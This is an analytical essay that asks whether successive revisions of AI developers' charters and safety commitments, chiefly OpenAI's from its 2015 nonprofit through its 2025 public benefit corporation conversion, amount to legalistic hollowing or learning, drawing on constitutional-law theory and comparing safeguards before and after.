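# Successive revisions of AI developers' charters and safety commitments: erosion or learning?

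## What would it mean to hollow out a safety commitment?

In 2019 OpenAI took on investors and capped their returns at 100 times their investment. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a legal form that requires directors to balance profit against a public purpose but doesn't cap investors' returns. Gadinis (2026) lists both arrangements in lecture slides on corporate AI law and calls the newer one untested.

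AI developers have revised their charters and safety commitments many times. Critics say the companies have hollowed them out step by step. The companies say they are learning, being candid and adapting to competition. Both sides are often describing the same amendments, so it helps to define hollowing out before judging them.

A founding charter consists of the documents that fix a company's purpose and control, such as the certificate of incorporation and the operating agreement. OpenAI's also includes a 2018 statement of principles titled Charter, and the capitalised word always refers to that text here. Several developers have organised themselves as public benefit corporations (PBCs), which are for-profit companies whose directors must balance the shareholders' interests, the interests of those the company's conduct affects, and a stated public purpose. Anthropic, which makes the Claude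 models, took that form in 2021. Elon Musk's xAI was a PBC in Nevada for about a year and then, as Gadinis notes, reverted to an ordinary corporation.

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which model capabilities it regards as dangerous and what it will do when a model has them. A threshold is the capability level at which the policy requires extra safeguards. Anthropic published its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, and OpenAI published its Preparedness Framework that December.

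The unusual charters grew out of a conflict over money. According to *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* (2025), a chapter in the *Harvard Law Review*, commentators had warned of the dangers of advanced AI well before ChatGPT, partly because a very capable system might pursue the goal people gave it and disregard other things they value. Microsoft then invested $10 billion in OpenAI within a few months of ChatGPT's debut in November 2022. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk* (Fried and Reiter, 2026) describes a tension built into both OpenAI and Anthropic: each raises billions from investors who want a profit, then lets self-appointed guardians decide how much of that profit to give up for the mission.

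Safety frameworks apply to individual models. The company commits while the dangerous model is still hypothetical and restraint requires little sacrifice. Later, when the model is trained and a rival is about to launch, most incentives will favour release.

### The five parts of a constraint

Any safety commitment has five parts: what triggers it, what it requires, who decides, how the company can amend it, and who outside the company can enforce it. Suppose a hypothetical developer has a rule headed "Stopping for dangerous models". The middle column below gives the rule as the company first adopted it, and the right-hand column gives a later version under the same heading.

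| Part | First version | Later version |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A model can break into a well-defended computer network without human help | A model can do so reliably, and at a scale that no available tool matches |
| Requirement | No release until outside testers have failed for thirty days to defeat the safeguards | No release until the company has assessed the risk and appropriately mitigated it |
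| Decider | Three directors who own no shares | The chief executive, after hearing those three directors |
| Amendment | All three directors must agree, with sixty days' public notice | A majority of the full board must agree, with notice afterwards |
| Outside enforcement | The state attorney general can sue | The company publishes a yearly report on its compliance |

Nothing in the right-hand column looks like a repeal. If a journalist asked whether the company still had a rule about stopping for dangerous models, the company could truthfully say yes.

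The new trigger compares the model with tools that are already available, so it rises whenever a rival releases something stronger. The new requirement replaces a fact that outside testers can report, that they tried for thirty days and failed, with the company's own judgment that it has "appropriately" mitigated a risk. As for the decider, a chief executive answers for revenue as well as safety. A company can also change the decider without changing the text, by replacing the people who hold the position. *Novel Corporate Governance Structures* (Fan and Nguyen, 2025) recounts how OpenAI ousted its chief executive, Sam Altman, then rehired him and reconfigured its board.

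Loosening the rules for amending a commitment does not immediately make the company freer to release a model, but it makes every later change easier. A power to remove the people who decide has much the same effect. Fried and Reiter describe a "kill switch" at Anthropic that allows a supermajority of investors to dismiss the company's guardians. Weaker enforcement also goes unnoticed until someone needs to enforce the commitment. For example, the public can read a yearly report but cannot use it to take the company to court.

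The rule works only if all five parts work, so small losses multiply. Suppose each part once held every time, and a revision to each now makes it fail in one case out of ten, independently of the others. The rule then holds in 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, of the cases that should trigger it. Real failures would not be independent, and nobody can measure them this precisely. But the example shows how a board could approve five modest changes in good faith and end up with a rule that fails two times in five.

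A company can also tighten these parts of a commitment. It might lower the trigger, bring in a second outside tester, or lengthen the notice period. Such changes are evidence against any claim of erosion, though it matters which parts they affect. A lower trigger adds little protection if the chief executive decides whether the model has reached it.

### Where the idea comes from

Political scientists and constitutional lawyers identified the pattern by studying governments. *On Democratic Backsliding* (Bermeo, 2016) defines executive aggrandizement as elected leaders weakening the checks on their own power one by one, through legal channels, without anyone seizing office. In 2010, Turkey's leader, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, won a national referendum on some two dozen constitutional changes, which gave the president the power to name fourteen of the seventeen judges on the Constitutional Court.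 Because such changes come by a vote or by the decree of a freely elected official, their makers can present them as the people's will. Bermeo also acknowledges that many of the Turkish measures challenged military and civilian elites whose own democratic credentials were poor.

That ambiguity is the main difficulty in Scheppele (2018), *Autocratic Legalism*. She defines autocratic legalism as the use of electoral mandates together with constitutional and legal change to serve an illiberal agenda. Her leading case is Hungary, where Viktor Orbán's party won 68 per cent of the seats in 2010 with 53 per cent of the vote, under a constitution that a single two-thirds vote could amend. Orbán enlarged the Constitutional Court and also let individuals bring complaints to it, which was likely to increase its caseload and create a real need for more judges. Critics could not tell from this reform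 alone whether he was packing the court or giving it resources. Scheppele looks instead for a concerted and sustained attack on the institutions that hold a leader to account. Her concept includes intent, so a leader with the ambition and the legal tools is a legalistic autocrat whether or not the project succeeds.

A text can also be empty from the day it is signed. According to *Constitutional Variation among Strains of Authoritarianism* (Law and Versteeg 2014), sham constitutions neither constrain the state's powers nor describe them accurately, and exist mainly to make the state look good to the world. In an interview published by the University of Virginia, Versteeg said that only 12.3 per cent of the countries whose constitutions prohibit torture fully uphold the ban. Other authoritarian constitutions are open about the state's control. Saudi Arabia's, for example, requires the media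 to use courteous language and conform to state regulation.

Law and Versteeg also scored countries on how far they fell short of their own promises. As Law explained in I-CONnect's *Uganda at 50 and the problem of “sham constitutions”* (2012), the worst scores go to states that promise many rights and fail to uphold them (Sudan came last, with Zimbabwe close behind), while a state that promises little does tolerably well however it behaves. Likewise, a developer that deletes a promise it never meant to keep would become more honest, but there would be one fewer promise that anyone could hold it to. The developer can therefore truthfully say that the deletion made it more candid without settling whether the public lost anything.

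For the mechanics, the most useful scheme is that of Mahoney and Thelen, in *A Theory of Gradual Institutional Change*, who distinguish four modes of change:

- **Displacement** replaces existing rules with new ones. Market institutions in China and Cuba, for example, have competed with the older state-controlled arrangements and may slowly overtake them.
- **Layering** attaches new rules to old ones and so alters how the old ones work. A school system that adds vouchers keeps its neighbourhood schools, but over time the vouchers can undermine them and the local financing behind them.
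- **Drift** leaves the rule alone while outside conditions change its effect. Japan's ruling Liberal Democrats neglected to move parliamentary seats towards the cities as voters moved there, and this helped them stay dominant.
- **Conversion** also leaves the wording alone, but people put it to new use. The YMCA began with a primarily religious mission, and new leaders redirected it to broader community work.

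The invented rule could change in any of these ways. The table shows displacement, clause by clause. Layering would occur if the company kept the first version and added an exception for "limited previews". Drift would occur if attackers' tools improved so much that thirty days of failed attacks no longer proved anything, and nobody lengthened the period. Conversion would occur if the three directors began to read "without human help" as excluding any test in which an engineer had installed the software.

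Mahoney and Thelen argue that the mode of change depends on whether defenders of the old rule can veto changes and on how much discretion people have in applying it. Strong vetoes favour layering when discretion is low and drift when it is high. Weak vetoes favour displacement when discretion is low and conversion when it is high. They were writing mainly about political institutions, but we can use their scheme to guess how AI developers' commitments will change. A founding charter that needs outside consent to amend would probably gain additions or become outdated, while a safety framework that the company's own leadership can rewrite would probably be replaced or reinterpreted.

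Interpretation can also strengthen a rule. Mahoney and Thelen cite the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which was weak, more or less by design, when Congress created it in 1964. Officials and civil rights groups then brought cases, courts read the law broadly, and a weak provision became one of the strongest affirmative action regimes in the world.

### A definition that can fail

Legalistic hollowing means emptying a constraint through changes that each follow the rules, while its name and outward form survive. A charge like that is worth making only if it could turn out false. Four things have to hold:

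1. The earlier version had force. In some realistic situation it would have made the company do something that it would otherwise not have done.
2. In that same situation the later version leaves the company free, even after one counts everything that tightened and every safeguard that moved to another document.
3. Each step followed the procedure in force at the time.
4. The name and outward form stayed.

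If the earlier version of a commitment never had force, the commitment was a sham from the start and could not be hollowed out. If a step in revising it broke the procedure, that step was a breach. A company that deletes both a rule and its heading has repealed the rule openly. If a revision's gains make up for its losses, the company has simply amended the rule, perhaps for the better. Pure drift also falls outside the definition because nobody changes the commitment, although the public may end up just as exposed.

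The test depends on facts as well as the wording of a commitment. OpenAI's cap on returns, for instance, would have limited its investors only if they stood to earn more than 100 times what they had invested.

How often a company revises its safety commitments is weak evidence of either erosion or learning. Versteeg and Zackin (2016), in *Constitutions Unentrenched*, examined regions that had moved away from hard-to-amend constitutions, and found drafters who tried to limit officials' discretion by writing highly specific texts and updating them as circumstances changed. A safety framework on its fifth version could be that sort of document. A better sign is whether successive versions give the company more or less discretion.

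Hollowing is not always bad either, and showing that a constraint was lost doesn't settle whether it was worth having. Britain's House of Lords kept its name through a century of lawful reform. As Mahoney and Thelen recount, a Liberal government curbed its powers in 1911, a Conservative one added life peers in 1958, and a Labour one removed most of the hereditary members around 2000. Those reforms hollowed out much of the old aristocratic chamber, and few democrats regret it.

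Disputes about AI companies often conflate three claims that need different evidence. The first is that a constraint weakened, which can usually be settled by applying both versions of the text to the same situation. The second is that constraints weakened cumulatively, leaving the company freer at the end of the series of revisions than at the beginning. Showing this requires weighing the loosening changes against the tightening ones across the whole series, so a critic who lists only the loosening changes has not shown it. The third is that someone intended the result. Comparing texts cannot establish this, because a board that meant to free itself might leave the same documents as a board that Mahoney and Thelen would describe as adding one small element at a time. Establishing intent requires evidence about people, such as emails, minutes, testimony, or a pattern that innocent explanations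 fit badly.

As defined here, a revision hollows out a commitment only if it weakens it, and a series of revisions does so only if the weakening accumulates. The definition deliberately does not require intent, unlike Scheppele's account, in which autocrats act knowingly.

"Hollowing out" is a borrowed phrase and does not appear to be an established term in writing on AI companies. The nearest label is probably "amoral drift," from the *Harvard Law Review* chapter. Fried and Reiter have the opposite worry, stressing the risk of installing guardians at all. They think that risk can explain why Anthropic gave investors a way to remove its guardians. On that view, weakening a guardian may be a sensible repair.

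The analogy is weakest on outside checks. Erdoğan and Orbán targeted courts whose job was to check them, whereas a safety framework is mostly a promise a company makes about itself, and the company usually keeps the right to rewrite it. Following the amendment procedure is therefore much weaker evidence in a company's favour than it would be if someone else had to agree.

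## What limits did OpenAI's founding documents set, and how did they change before 2025?

OpenAI began on 8 December 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit without shares or owners. Its certificate of incorporation, attached to its *Initial Registration Form* (2017) for California's registry of charities, defined its specific purpose as funding the research, development and distribution of AI technology. The founders irrevocably dedicated its property to charitable purposes, and no part of its income or assets could benefit a director, an officer or any other private person. If OpenAI closed, whatever remained after its debts had to go to another charity or to government for a public purpose.

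Those were hard limits, but the clause on openness was soft from the start. It said OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable." The words "seek" and "when applicable" left nearly every decision to OpenAI. In January 2016 the co-founder Ilya Sutskever proposed becoming less open as the lab got closer to building AI, and Elon Musk, another co-founder, agreed. OpenAI (2025) quoted that exchange in a court filing against Musk, so it had an incentive to choose an extract that helped its case. Also in 2016, OpenAI gave the US tax authority a much firmer account of its openness. According to Associated Press' *Documents show OpenAI's long journey from nonprofit to $157B valued company*, OpenAI described regular sharing of its research as central to its mission and promised to release software under open source licences.

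Under the bylaws, which took effect on 4 January 2016, OpenAI's directors were also the corporation's only voting members. As members, they elected and removed directors, voted on changes to the certificate of incorporation, and had the exclusive right to amend the bylaws. A majority of directors made a quorum, and a majority of those present could act. On a full board of seven, a quorum was four, so the rules allowed three people to rewrite the bylaws. The external check was the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who can enforce a charity's purpose.

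### How the mission changed its wording

In its 2025 filing, OpenAI said it had pursued the same mission since 2015: to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. The 2015 certificate doesn't mention AGI. The mission wording appears in the 2018 Charter, and OpenAI had added it to its amended articles of incorporation by April 2020. Not for Private Gain (2025), an open letter from legal scholars, AI researchers, nonprofit groups and former OpenAI employees, quotes those articles alongside the old language about private gain.

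This revision arguably tightened the certificate, because ensuring a good outcome for humanity is a much larger obligation than funding AI research, which a charity can do just by giving money. The phrase "benefits all of humanity" is also vaguer, which makes a breach harder to prove. Still, critics relied on the 2020 wording when they later argued that OpenAI could not lawfully give up control of its business.

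OpenAI has not used the word "safe" consistently when describing its mission. In the 2017 registration form, it hoped to help the world build "safe AI technology", without any need to generate a financial return. The Charter's one-sentence mission omits "safe", but the next sentence refers to "safe and beneficial AGI". In 2023 an OpenAI affiliate described the mission as ensuring that safe AGI is developed and benefits everyone, and by 2025 OpenAI was again using the Charter's one-sentence version. Because the wording varied so much between documents of the same period, one omission is weak evidence that OpenAI changed its priorities. These documents cannot establish whether or when OpenAI dropped the word "safely" from its annual tax returns, because none of them is a tax return.

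### The promise to stop competing

OpenAI wrote in the Charter that its "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity." A fiduciary duty is a legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit, as a trustee does. Humanity can't sue, so the enforceable duty was the one the nonprofit's directors owed to its charitable purpose, with the attorneys general acting for the public. OpenAI also promised to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders, and to avoid uses of AI that harm humanity or unduly concentrate power.

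The most unusual commitment, often called the stop-and-assist clause, was that OpenAI would stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI before it did. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years." This is a competitor clause, a provision that makes a developer's safety duty depend on what its rivals do.

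A rival with a 60 per cent chance of reaching AGI within two years would meet the Charter's typical condition on timing. But the clause's demanding requirement would apply only if OpenAI also judged the rival to be value-aligned and safety-conscious, and the Charter didn't assign that judgment to anyone else. A developer that considers itself the most careful in the field could always conclude that its rivals fell short. The Charter also had no amendment procedure and no way for outsiders to enforce the clause.

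OpenAI was at least candid in the Charter that, although it published most of its research in 2018, it expected safety and security concerns to reduce publication in future. This gave readers notice that OpenAI did not consider the certificate's open-source clause a firm promise.

### What the capped-profit company owed, and to whom

Money drove the next change. The nonprofit raised $130.5 million from donors, according to Not for Private Gain. Its leaders estimated that AGI would take about $10 billion. In March 2019 OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP, a limited partnership that could take investors' money and give employees a stake, and called it a "capped-profit" company. The duties ran as follows:

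- The nonprofit's directors owed their duty to the charitable purpose, and their board controlled the partnership.
- The partnership's "primary fiduciary obligation" was to advance the aims of the Charter.
- Investors and employees signed agreements accepting that this obligation came first, even if it cost them some or all of their stake.
- The partnership owed investors and employees a share of any profits it paid out, up to a cap.
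- Only a minority of the nonprofit's directors could hold stakes in the partnership, and those who did could not vote where investors' interests might conflict with the mission, including on payouts.

OpenAI restated these priorities as it added subsidiaries. Its *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023) governed an affiliate through which staff held stakes. Under the heading "Important", it ranked the mission and the Charter's principles above "any obligation to generate a profit". The company might never make a profit, and it could put all its cash into research without owing its members anything.

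These terms gave the Charter legal support it had lacked in 2018. Investors who wanted OpenAI to keep racing against a safer rival could no longer argue that profit came first, because they had agreed otherwise. In its announcement, OpenAI repeated that it was willing to merge with a value-aligned organisation, even if investors received little or nothing. But the agreements mainly protected OpenAI's freedom to put the mission first, and gave the public no new right to make it do so.

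The same transaction also got around the strictest limit in the 2015 certificate, the ban on enriching private persons. OpenAI, Inc. was still bound by it, but its new subsidiary was not, and most of the staff moved there. OpenAI announced that "OpenAI" would now refer to the partnership and that the original charity would be called "OpenAI Nonprofit". Mahoney and Thelen's term for this kind of change is layering, since OpenAI left the old prohibition in place and added a new body that was not subject to it.

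OpenAI made the 2019 change publicly. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, the company explained that the nonprofit had transferred assets in exchange for a capped stake at an independently assessed value, plus the right to all profits left over once everyone else had reached their caps. OpenAI argues that a charity relying on donations would have fallen behind companies with no duty to the public. GPT-3, which it released in 2020, took more than 17,000 times the computing power of GPT-1 two years earlier. The need for capital was real, and on that evidence the change looks more like adaptation than a pretext.

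### What the cap was worth

The hundredfold cap applied to investors in the first round. Someone who put in $10 million could therefore receive up to:

$10 million × 100 = $1 billion

If that stake's share of profits came to $1.5 billion, the investor would keep $1 billion and the nonprofit would receive the other $500 million. If it came to $800 million, which is below the cap, the investor would keep all of it. In a talk published by Stanford's entrepreneurship programme (STVP, 2024), a speaker compared OpenAI's equity to a bond, because the company's obligation to investors is finite and ends once the company has paid it.

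The hundredfold cap on returns was becoming a real limit for early investors at about the time OpenAI moved to replace it. Not for Private Gain put OpenAI's valuation at $300 billion in April 2025. If we ignore dilution, the shrinking of an early stake as later investors buy in, anyone who invested at a valuation of $3 billion or less would have had a stake worth at least 100 times what they paid. Dilution would lower that threshold, and a paper valuation isn't a payout.

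OpenAI negotiated a cap with each later investor in advance and expected the multiples to fall in later rounds. *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*, a note on a web forum, reports that Altman said in 2021 that the cap was "single digits now". At nine times, a $10 million investment could return at most $90 million, compared with $1 billion at 100 times. The limit tightened because of how OpenAI applied its rule as the risk to investors fell.

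The forum note also cites reports from 2023, in The Information and The Economist, that the cap would rise by 20 per cent a year from 2025. OpenAI had not acknowledged this, according to the note. In its April 2025 court filing OpenAI described returns "up to a certain fixed point", which fits badly with a limit that rises every year, although the sentence was about the original design. The increase is therefore a press report that OpenAI has not confirmed. If the reports were right, a cap that started at 100 would after *t* years stand at:

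100 × 1.2ᵗ

After four years the cap would be about 207 times the investment, and after ten years about 619 times. The maximum payout on a $10 million stake would rise from $1 billion to $2.07 billion and then to $6.19 billion. An investment growing by less than 20 per cent a year would fall further below its cap every year. That would be a clear case of legalistic hollowing, because the company would still have had a profit cap, but returns would have been less and less likely to reach it. OpenAI replaced the arrangement in October 2025, so at most the first annual increase could have taken effect.

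### Microsoft and the arrival of AGI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and far more later, but its contract, as Not for Private Gain summarises it, gave it no right to AGI technologies. Altman told the US Senate in May 2023 that those were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern." While the cap limited how much investors could earn, this clause would have denied OpenAI's largest backer any claim on the technology that mattered most. The nonprofit could then have subsidised access to it or handed it to a government.

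That protection depended on someone recognising AGI when it arrived. OpenAI defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". This definition leaves much room for dispute, and tens of billions of dollars could depend on whether a system meets it. In December 2024 the Financial Times reported that the two companies had discussed removing the restriction.

Later reports describe a contract with more conventional limits. Business Chief's *OpenAI Caps Microsoft Revenue Share at US$38bn*, citing The Information, reports that a renegotiation in April 2026 capped the revenue OpenAI must share with Microsoft. Particle News, an aggregator, describes Microsoft's licence to the models as non-exclusive and running through 2032. A fixed end date would be much easier to apply than one that depends on AGI. But a licence can contain both, so these reports don't establish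 what became of the AGI clause.

### The December 2024 plan

By 2024 the structure had grown complicated. Fortune (2024) described a nonprofit that controlled a for-profit arm, which controlled a holding company, which controlled another for-profit. In the months after Altman's removal and return in November 2023, OpenAI also added five independent directors to its board, strengthened its conflict-of-interest policy and set up a whistleblower hotline.

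On 27 December 2024 OpenAI announced a plan to turn its for-profit arm into a Delaware public benefit corporation that would "run and control OpenAI's operations and business". The nonprofit would give up control and exchange its rights for shares, at a value set by independent financial advisers. It would be wealthy and would pursue charitable work in fields such as health care, education and science.

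OpenAI gave three connected reasons for changing its structure. It said it needed far more capital to compete with companies such as Meta and Google, which planned to spend up to $65 billion and $75 billion in 2025. Investors and recruits wanted conventional equity, which rivals could offer, and many potential investors had declined to take part in recent funding rounds. The existing structure also did not let the board "directly consider the interests of those who would finance the mission". By then some investors had secured terms that freed them from funding commitments, or let them redeem their money with interest, if OpenAI failed to simplify its capital structure. Those terms show that the pressure was real and that, before the public learned what would replace the existing structure, OpenAI had accepted a financial penalty for keeping it.

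The signatories of *Not for Private Gain*, who included the Nobel laureates Geoffrey Hinton, Oliver Hart and Joseph Stiglitz, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block the plan. They compared six safeguards before and after:

| Safeguard | Existing structure | December 2024 plan, as the signatories saw it |
|---|---|---|
| Profit ranks below the charitable purpose | Yes | No |
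| Attorneys general can enforce leaders' duty to that purpose | Yes | No |
| The nonprofit receives profits above investors' caps | Yes | Rumoured no |
| Independent directors form a majority | Yes | Unknown |
| AGI belongs to the nonprofit | Yes | No by default |
| OpenAI keeps its promise to stop and assist | Yes | Unknown |

The table makes the old structure look slightly better than it was, since the promise in the last row depended so heavily on OpenAI's own judgment. The objections about duty and enforcement are much stronger. Only shareholders can sue the directors of a public benefit corporation over how they balance profit against the public benefit, and those shareholders will mostly want more profit. In 2019, when someone asked OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, why it hadn't become a public benefit corporation, he replied that it needed custom rules: a fiduciary duty to the Charter,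 capped returns and full control by the nonprofit.

The signatories also argued that no price could make up for the loss of control. They imagined a charity devoted to the safe development of nuclear technology that sold its control of the Manhattan Project in 1943 and spent the proceeds on other good causes. They denied that competitive advantage justified giving up control, because the founders had designed a structure that would put OpenAI at some competitive disadvantage. OpenAI answers that a lab that falls behind can't ensure that anyone's AGI benefits humanity. The Charter supports OpenAI on this point, since OpenAI wrote there in 2018 that it had to be at the cutting edge to be effective.

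The signatories were plainly right that OpenAI could address investors' complaints without ending the nonprofit's control. Those complaints, as OpenAI reported them, were about profit caps and unfamiliar equity, and OpenAI soon addressed both while keeping the nonprofit in control. It announced in May 2025 that the nonprofit would stay in charge, and OpenAI's *Our structure* describes the October result as conventional equity under the nonprofit's continued control. The need for capital can explain why OpenAI removed the caps, but not why it had also proposed to end the nonprofit's control.

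### Is the 2018 Charter still in force?

OpenAI has not withdrawn the Charter, and the full text, including the stop-and-assist clause, was still on its website in August 2026. But in April 2026, *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) set out five new principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It did not mention the Charter. Euronews (2026) compared the two documents and reported the new one as a change of principles.

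The new principles keep the mission sentence but contain no promise to stop competing with anyone. In the nearest passage, OpenAI expects that it will at times need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work." This is broader than the old clause in one respect, because it allows for a halt even when no rival is ahead. But it is much weaker, because it only predicts what OpenAI will need to do, without committing it to anything, and has no trigger comparable to the two-year test. Altman promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change", but the new principles do not state whether the Charter still binds OpenAI, which would have been easy to include.

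The Charter remains public and unamended, but a newer statement omits the Charter's most demanding promise. The Charter's legal backing is more doubtful, because the agreements that ranked it above profit applied to stakes in OpenAI's capped-profit business. In October 2025, OpenAI turned that business into a corporation with ordinary shares.

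## What did OpenAI's 2025 conversion keep, drop and add?

OpenAI announced on 5 May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after all. It expected the nonprofit to be a "large shareholder" of the new PBC but didn't explain what the nonprofit's control would consist of. The attorneys general of Delaware and California spent most of the next six months negotiating the terms of that control.

Kathy Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, opened her review in October 2024. Her office later credited "engagement and prompting" by her and Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, for OpenAI's change of mind (Delaware Department of Justice, *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization*, 2025). In *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), Taylor, the chair of OpenAI's board, acknowledged "several changes" after talks with the two offices but didn't list them. Delaware rarely intervenes over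 a corporate charter, and usually does so over the business activities of nonprofit hospitals, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *How Delaware helped keep OpenAI from turning into a typical for-profit company*. Meanwhile, according to The Fletcher School, the $6.6 billion that investors had put in during late 2024 would turn into debt unless OpenAI converted.

The campaigners who had opposed the December 2024 plan wrote to both attorneys general again on 12 May. Not For Private Gain (2025) argued that the power to choose a PBC's directors wouldn't by itself protect the mission, because PBC directors must balance profit against purpose, whoever appoints them. If the nonprofit fired a director for favouring profit, the replacement would have the same legal duty and might have to make the same choice. The campaigners therefore asked for a duty in the PBC's certificate of incorporation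 to put the mission first. They also wanted either strong powers for the nonprofit, including the power to fire directors, or some other independent means of enforcement. In a letter to Bonta three days later, OpenAI (2025) said it was complying with the law and would continue to.

OpenAI signed a memorandum with California on 27 October, and Jennings issued a statement of no objection the next day, when the deal closed. The campaigners got part of what they had asked for. The mission would come first on safety and security questions, and the nonprofit could fire directors, although other shareholders could too.

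### Who owns OpenAI and who controls it

The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation and the business became OpenAI Group PBC. OpenAI reports that, at closing, the Foundation held 26 per cent of the PBC, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27 per cent, and current and former employees and other investors held the remaining 47 per cent.

The Foundation's control of the PBC comes from a special class of shares, Class N, that only it holds. Fortune (2026) confused ownership with control when it described the Foundation as having ceded "74% control". Under the California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the Class N shares give the Foundation's board the sole power to appoint the PBC's directors and the power to remove them. The PBC also needs the Foundation's written approval to change its public-benefit article, sell material assets, amend its governance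 guidelines or, with limited exceptions, create new shares that vote on directors.

Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) points to a provision in the PBC's certificate that lets two-thirds of the shareholders dismiss a director, though they can't remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. The campaigners worry that investors will use this power against directors who seem too devoted to the mission. That would have been hard at closing. Assuming one vote per share, if the Foundation had voted its 26 per cent against a dismissal, holders of about 90 per cent of the other shares (66.7 of 74 percentage points) would have had to vote for it. The Foundation would then choose the replacement.

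The larger loss was the nonprofit's power to run the business. Before October 2025 it wholly owned the entity that managed the company, so its board could make business decisions itself. Now the nonprofit mostly chooses the people who make them.

### The safeguards before and after

The table applies the campaigners' list of safeguards to the structure that OpenAI adopted in October 2025.

| Safeguard | 2019 to October 2025 | Since October 2025 |
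|---|---|---|
| Mission ranks above profit | Yes, in every decision | Only on safety and security issues |
| Nonprofit control | Full management of the business | Appoints and removes directors; approves safety decisions and some structural changes |
| Profit caps | Yes, with the excess going to the nonprofit | No; the Foundation has a 26 per cent stake and a warrant |
| Board independence | Majority independent | Majority independent, but the PBC's board judges who qualifies |
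| Attorney-general oversight | Covers the whole business, through the nonprofit | Covers the Foundation's narrower powers and about 20 written terms |
| Stop-and-assist promise | In the Charter, which ranked above profit | In the Charter, which the PBC must publish, but not in the PBC's certificate |
| AGI reserved for the nonprofit | Yes | No |

OpenAI removed the profit caps openly, so this was a repeal and doesn't count as legalistic hollowing. Whether the Foundation got a fair price for them is harder to judge. Its stake before the change was reportedly about 2 per cent, but it was also entitled to everything above the investors' caps. OpenAI hasn't disclosed the total of those caps. Suppose it was $1 trillion, and ignore the small earlier stake, later dilution and the warrant:

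| Total profits paid out | Nonprofit's share under the caps | Foundation's share at 26 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| $0.5 trillion | Nothing | $0.13 trillion |
| $1.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion | $0.35 trillion |
| $5 trillion | $4 trillion | $1.3 trillion |

The Foundation does better under the new terms if OpenAI is merely very successful, and far worse if AGI brings in the enormous profits the caps were designed for. Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* cites the writer Zvi Mowshowitz, who thought a fair exchange would have left the nonprofit with more than half the shares.

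The warrant is meant to give back some of this lost upside. It entitles the Foundation to more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years, or about 16.6 per cent a year. OpenAI hasn't published how many shares are involved. Not For Private Gain warns that the warrant will make the Foundation favour speed when caution would serve the public better. That seems a fair worry about growth in general. But OpenAI says the payout depends on the share price when the warrant expires, so rushing out one model would increase the payout only if the resulting rise in price lasted until about 2040.

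Under its old contract, Microsoft would have lost access to OpenAI's models if OpenAI declared that it had built AGI. Transformer reports that under the October 2025 terms, Microsoft keeps its access through 2032, including to any human-level system, and that a panel of independent experts must verify a declaration of AGI. The nonprofit can still use its safety powers over a human-level system, but it no longer has a reserved right to decide what the system is for.

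### When must directors ignore profit?

Directors of a public benefit corporation usually balance profit and purpose. OpenAI Group's certificate of incorporation makes an exception for "safety and security issues related to the OpenAI enterprise," on which directors may consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

Directors must ignore profit when they decide safety and security issues, but the memorandum doesn't define those issues exhaustively. The term covers everything that members of the Safety and Security Committee decide in that role, as well as the PBC board's decisions on the same matters. The rule's scope therefore depends largely on the committee's remit, which is to oversee safety and security practices "with respect to model development and deployment."

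Suppose tests show that a new model can break into corporate networks, and that a two-month delay to strengthen its safeguards would cost $2 billion in sales. Whether to delay is a security decision about deploying a model, so the rule applies, and the directors can't count the $2 billion as a loss to shareholders.

Suppose the same directors are deciding whether to lobby against a bill that would require outside safety tests. The bill concerns safety, but lobbying isn't part of developing or deploying a model. Not For Private Gain expressed regret that the rule doesn't explicitly cover lobbying. The directors could probably weigh what the bill would cost shareholders, as they could at any other PBC.

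Many decisions are harder to classify. A military contract could be an ordinary sale or a decision about where to deploy a model, and a budget that divides computing power between products and safety research is similarly ambiguous. The memorandum doesn't assign anyone to classify such cases, so the directors will usually do it themselves. If they treat a decision as commercial, they may consider profit. A court could correct them later, but only if someone with the power to sue found out.

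Directors who consider only the mission, as the rule requires, won't always choose caution. A director could sincerely conclude that an early release benefits humanity because the revenue will keep OpenAI at the frontier or because the model will speed up medical research. The rule bars directors from treating shareholders' wealth as a goal, but they can still treat revenue as a means to the mission.

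The wording of the mission therefore matters. Fortune reported that OpenAI had removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, and quoted a critic, Ebrahim, who took the changes as a sign that OpenAI was putting profit ahead of safety. The attorneys general relied on a different text. California's terms kept the mission in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation and required the PBC to adopt it. Jennings's office described that mission as including the safe development and distribution of AGI. A director who ignored safety would have trouble reconciling that with Delaware's published reading.

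### The Safety and Security Committee and the two boards

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee existed before the conversion, and OpenAI describes its role as unchanged. The committee can require measures to reduce a risk, up to halting a model's release, even when the model is within OpenAI's own risk thresholds. The attorneys general made this power harder to remove by requiring that the committee remain part of the OpenAI Foundation and that its chair not be a director of the public benefit corporation (PBC). The chair, Carnegie Mellon machine-learning professor Zico Kolter, can attend all PBC board and committee meetings. He must receive the information that PBC directors regularly receive, plus any other safety information they get.

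The Foundation and the PBC also had to sign a contract giving the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security. The scope of that right is uncertain. It has to match the committee's practice before the conversion, and the fullest statement of the committee's authority is a resolution the nonprofit's board passed in September 2024. OpenAI had published neither the resolution nor the contract by September 2026, when Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed its compliance and asked for both.

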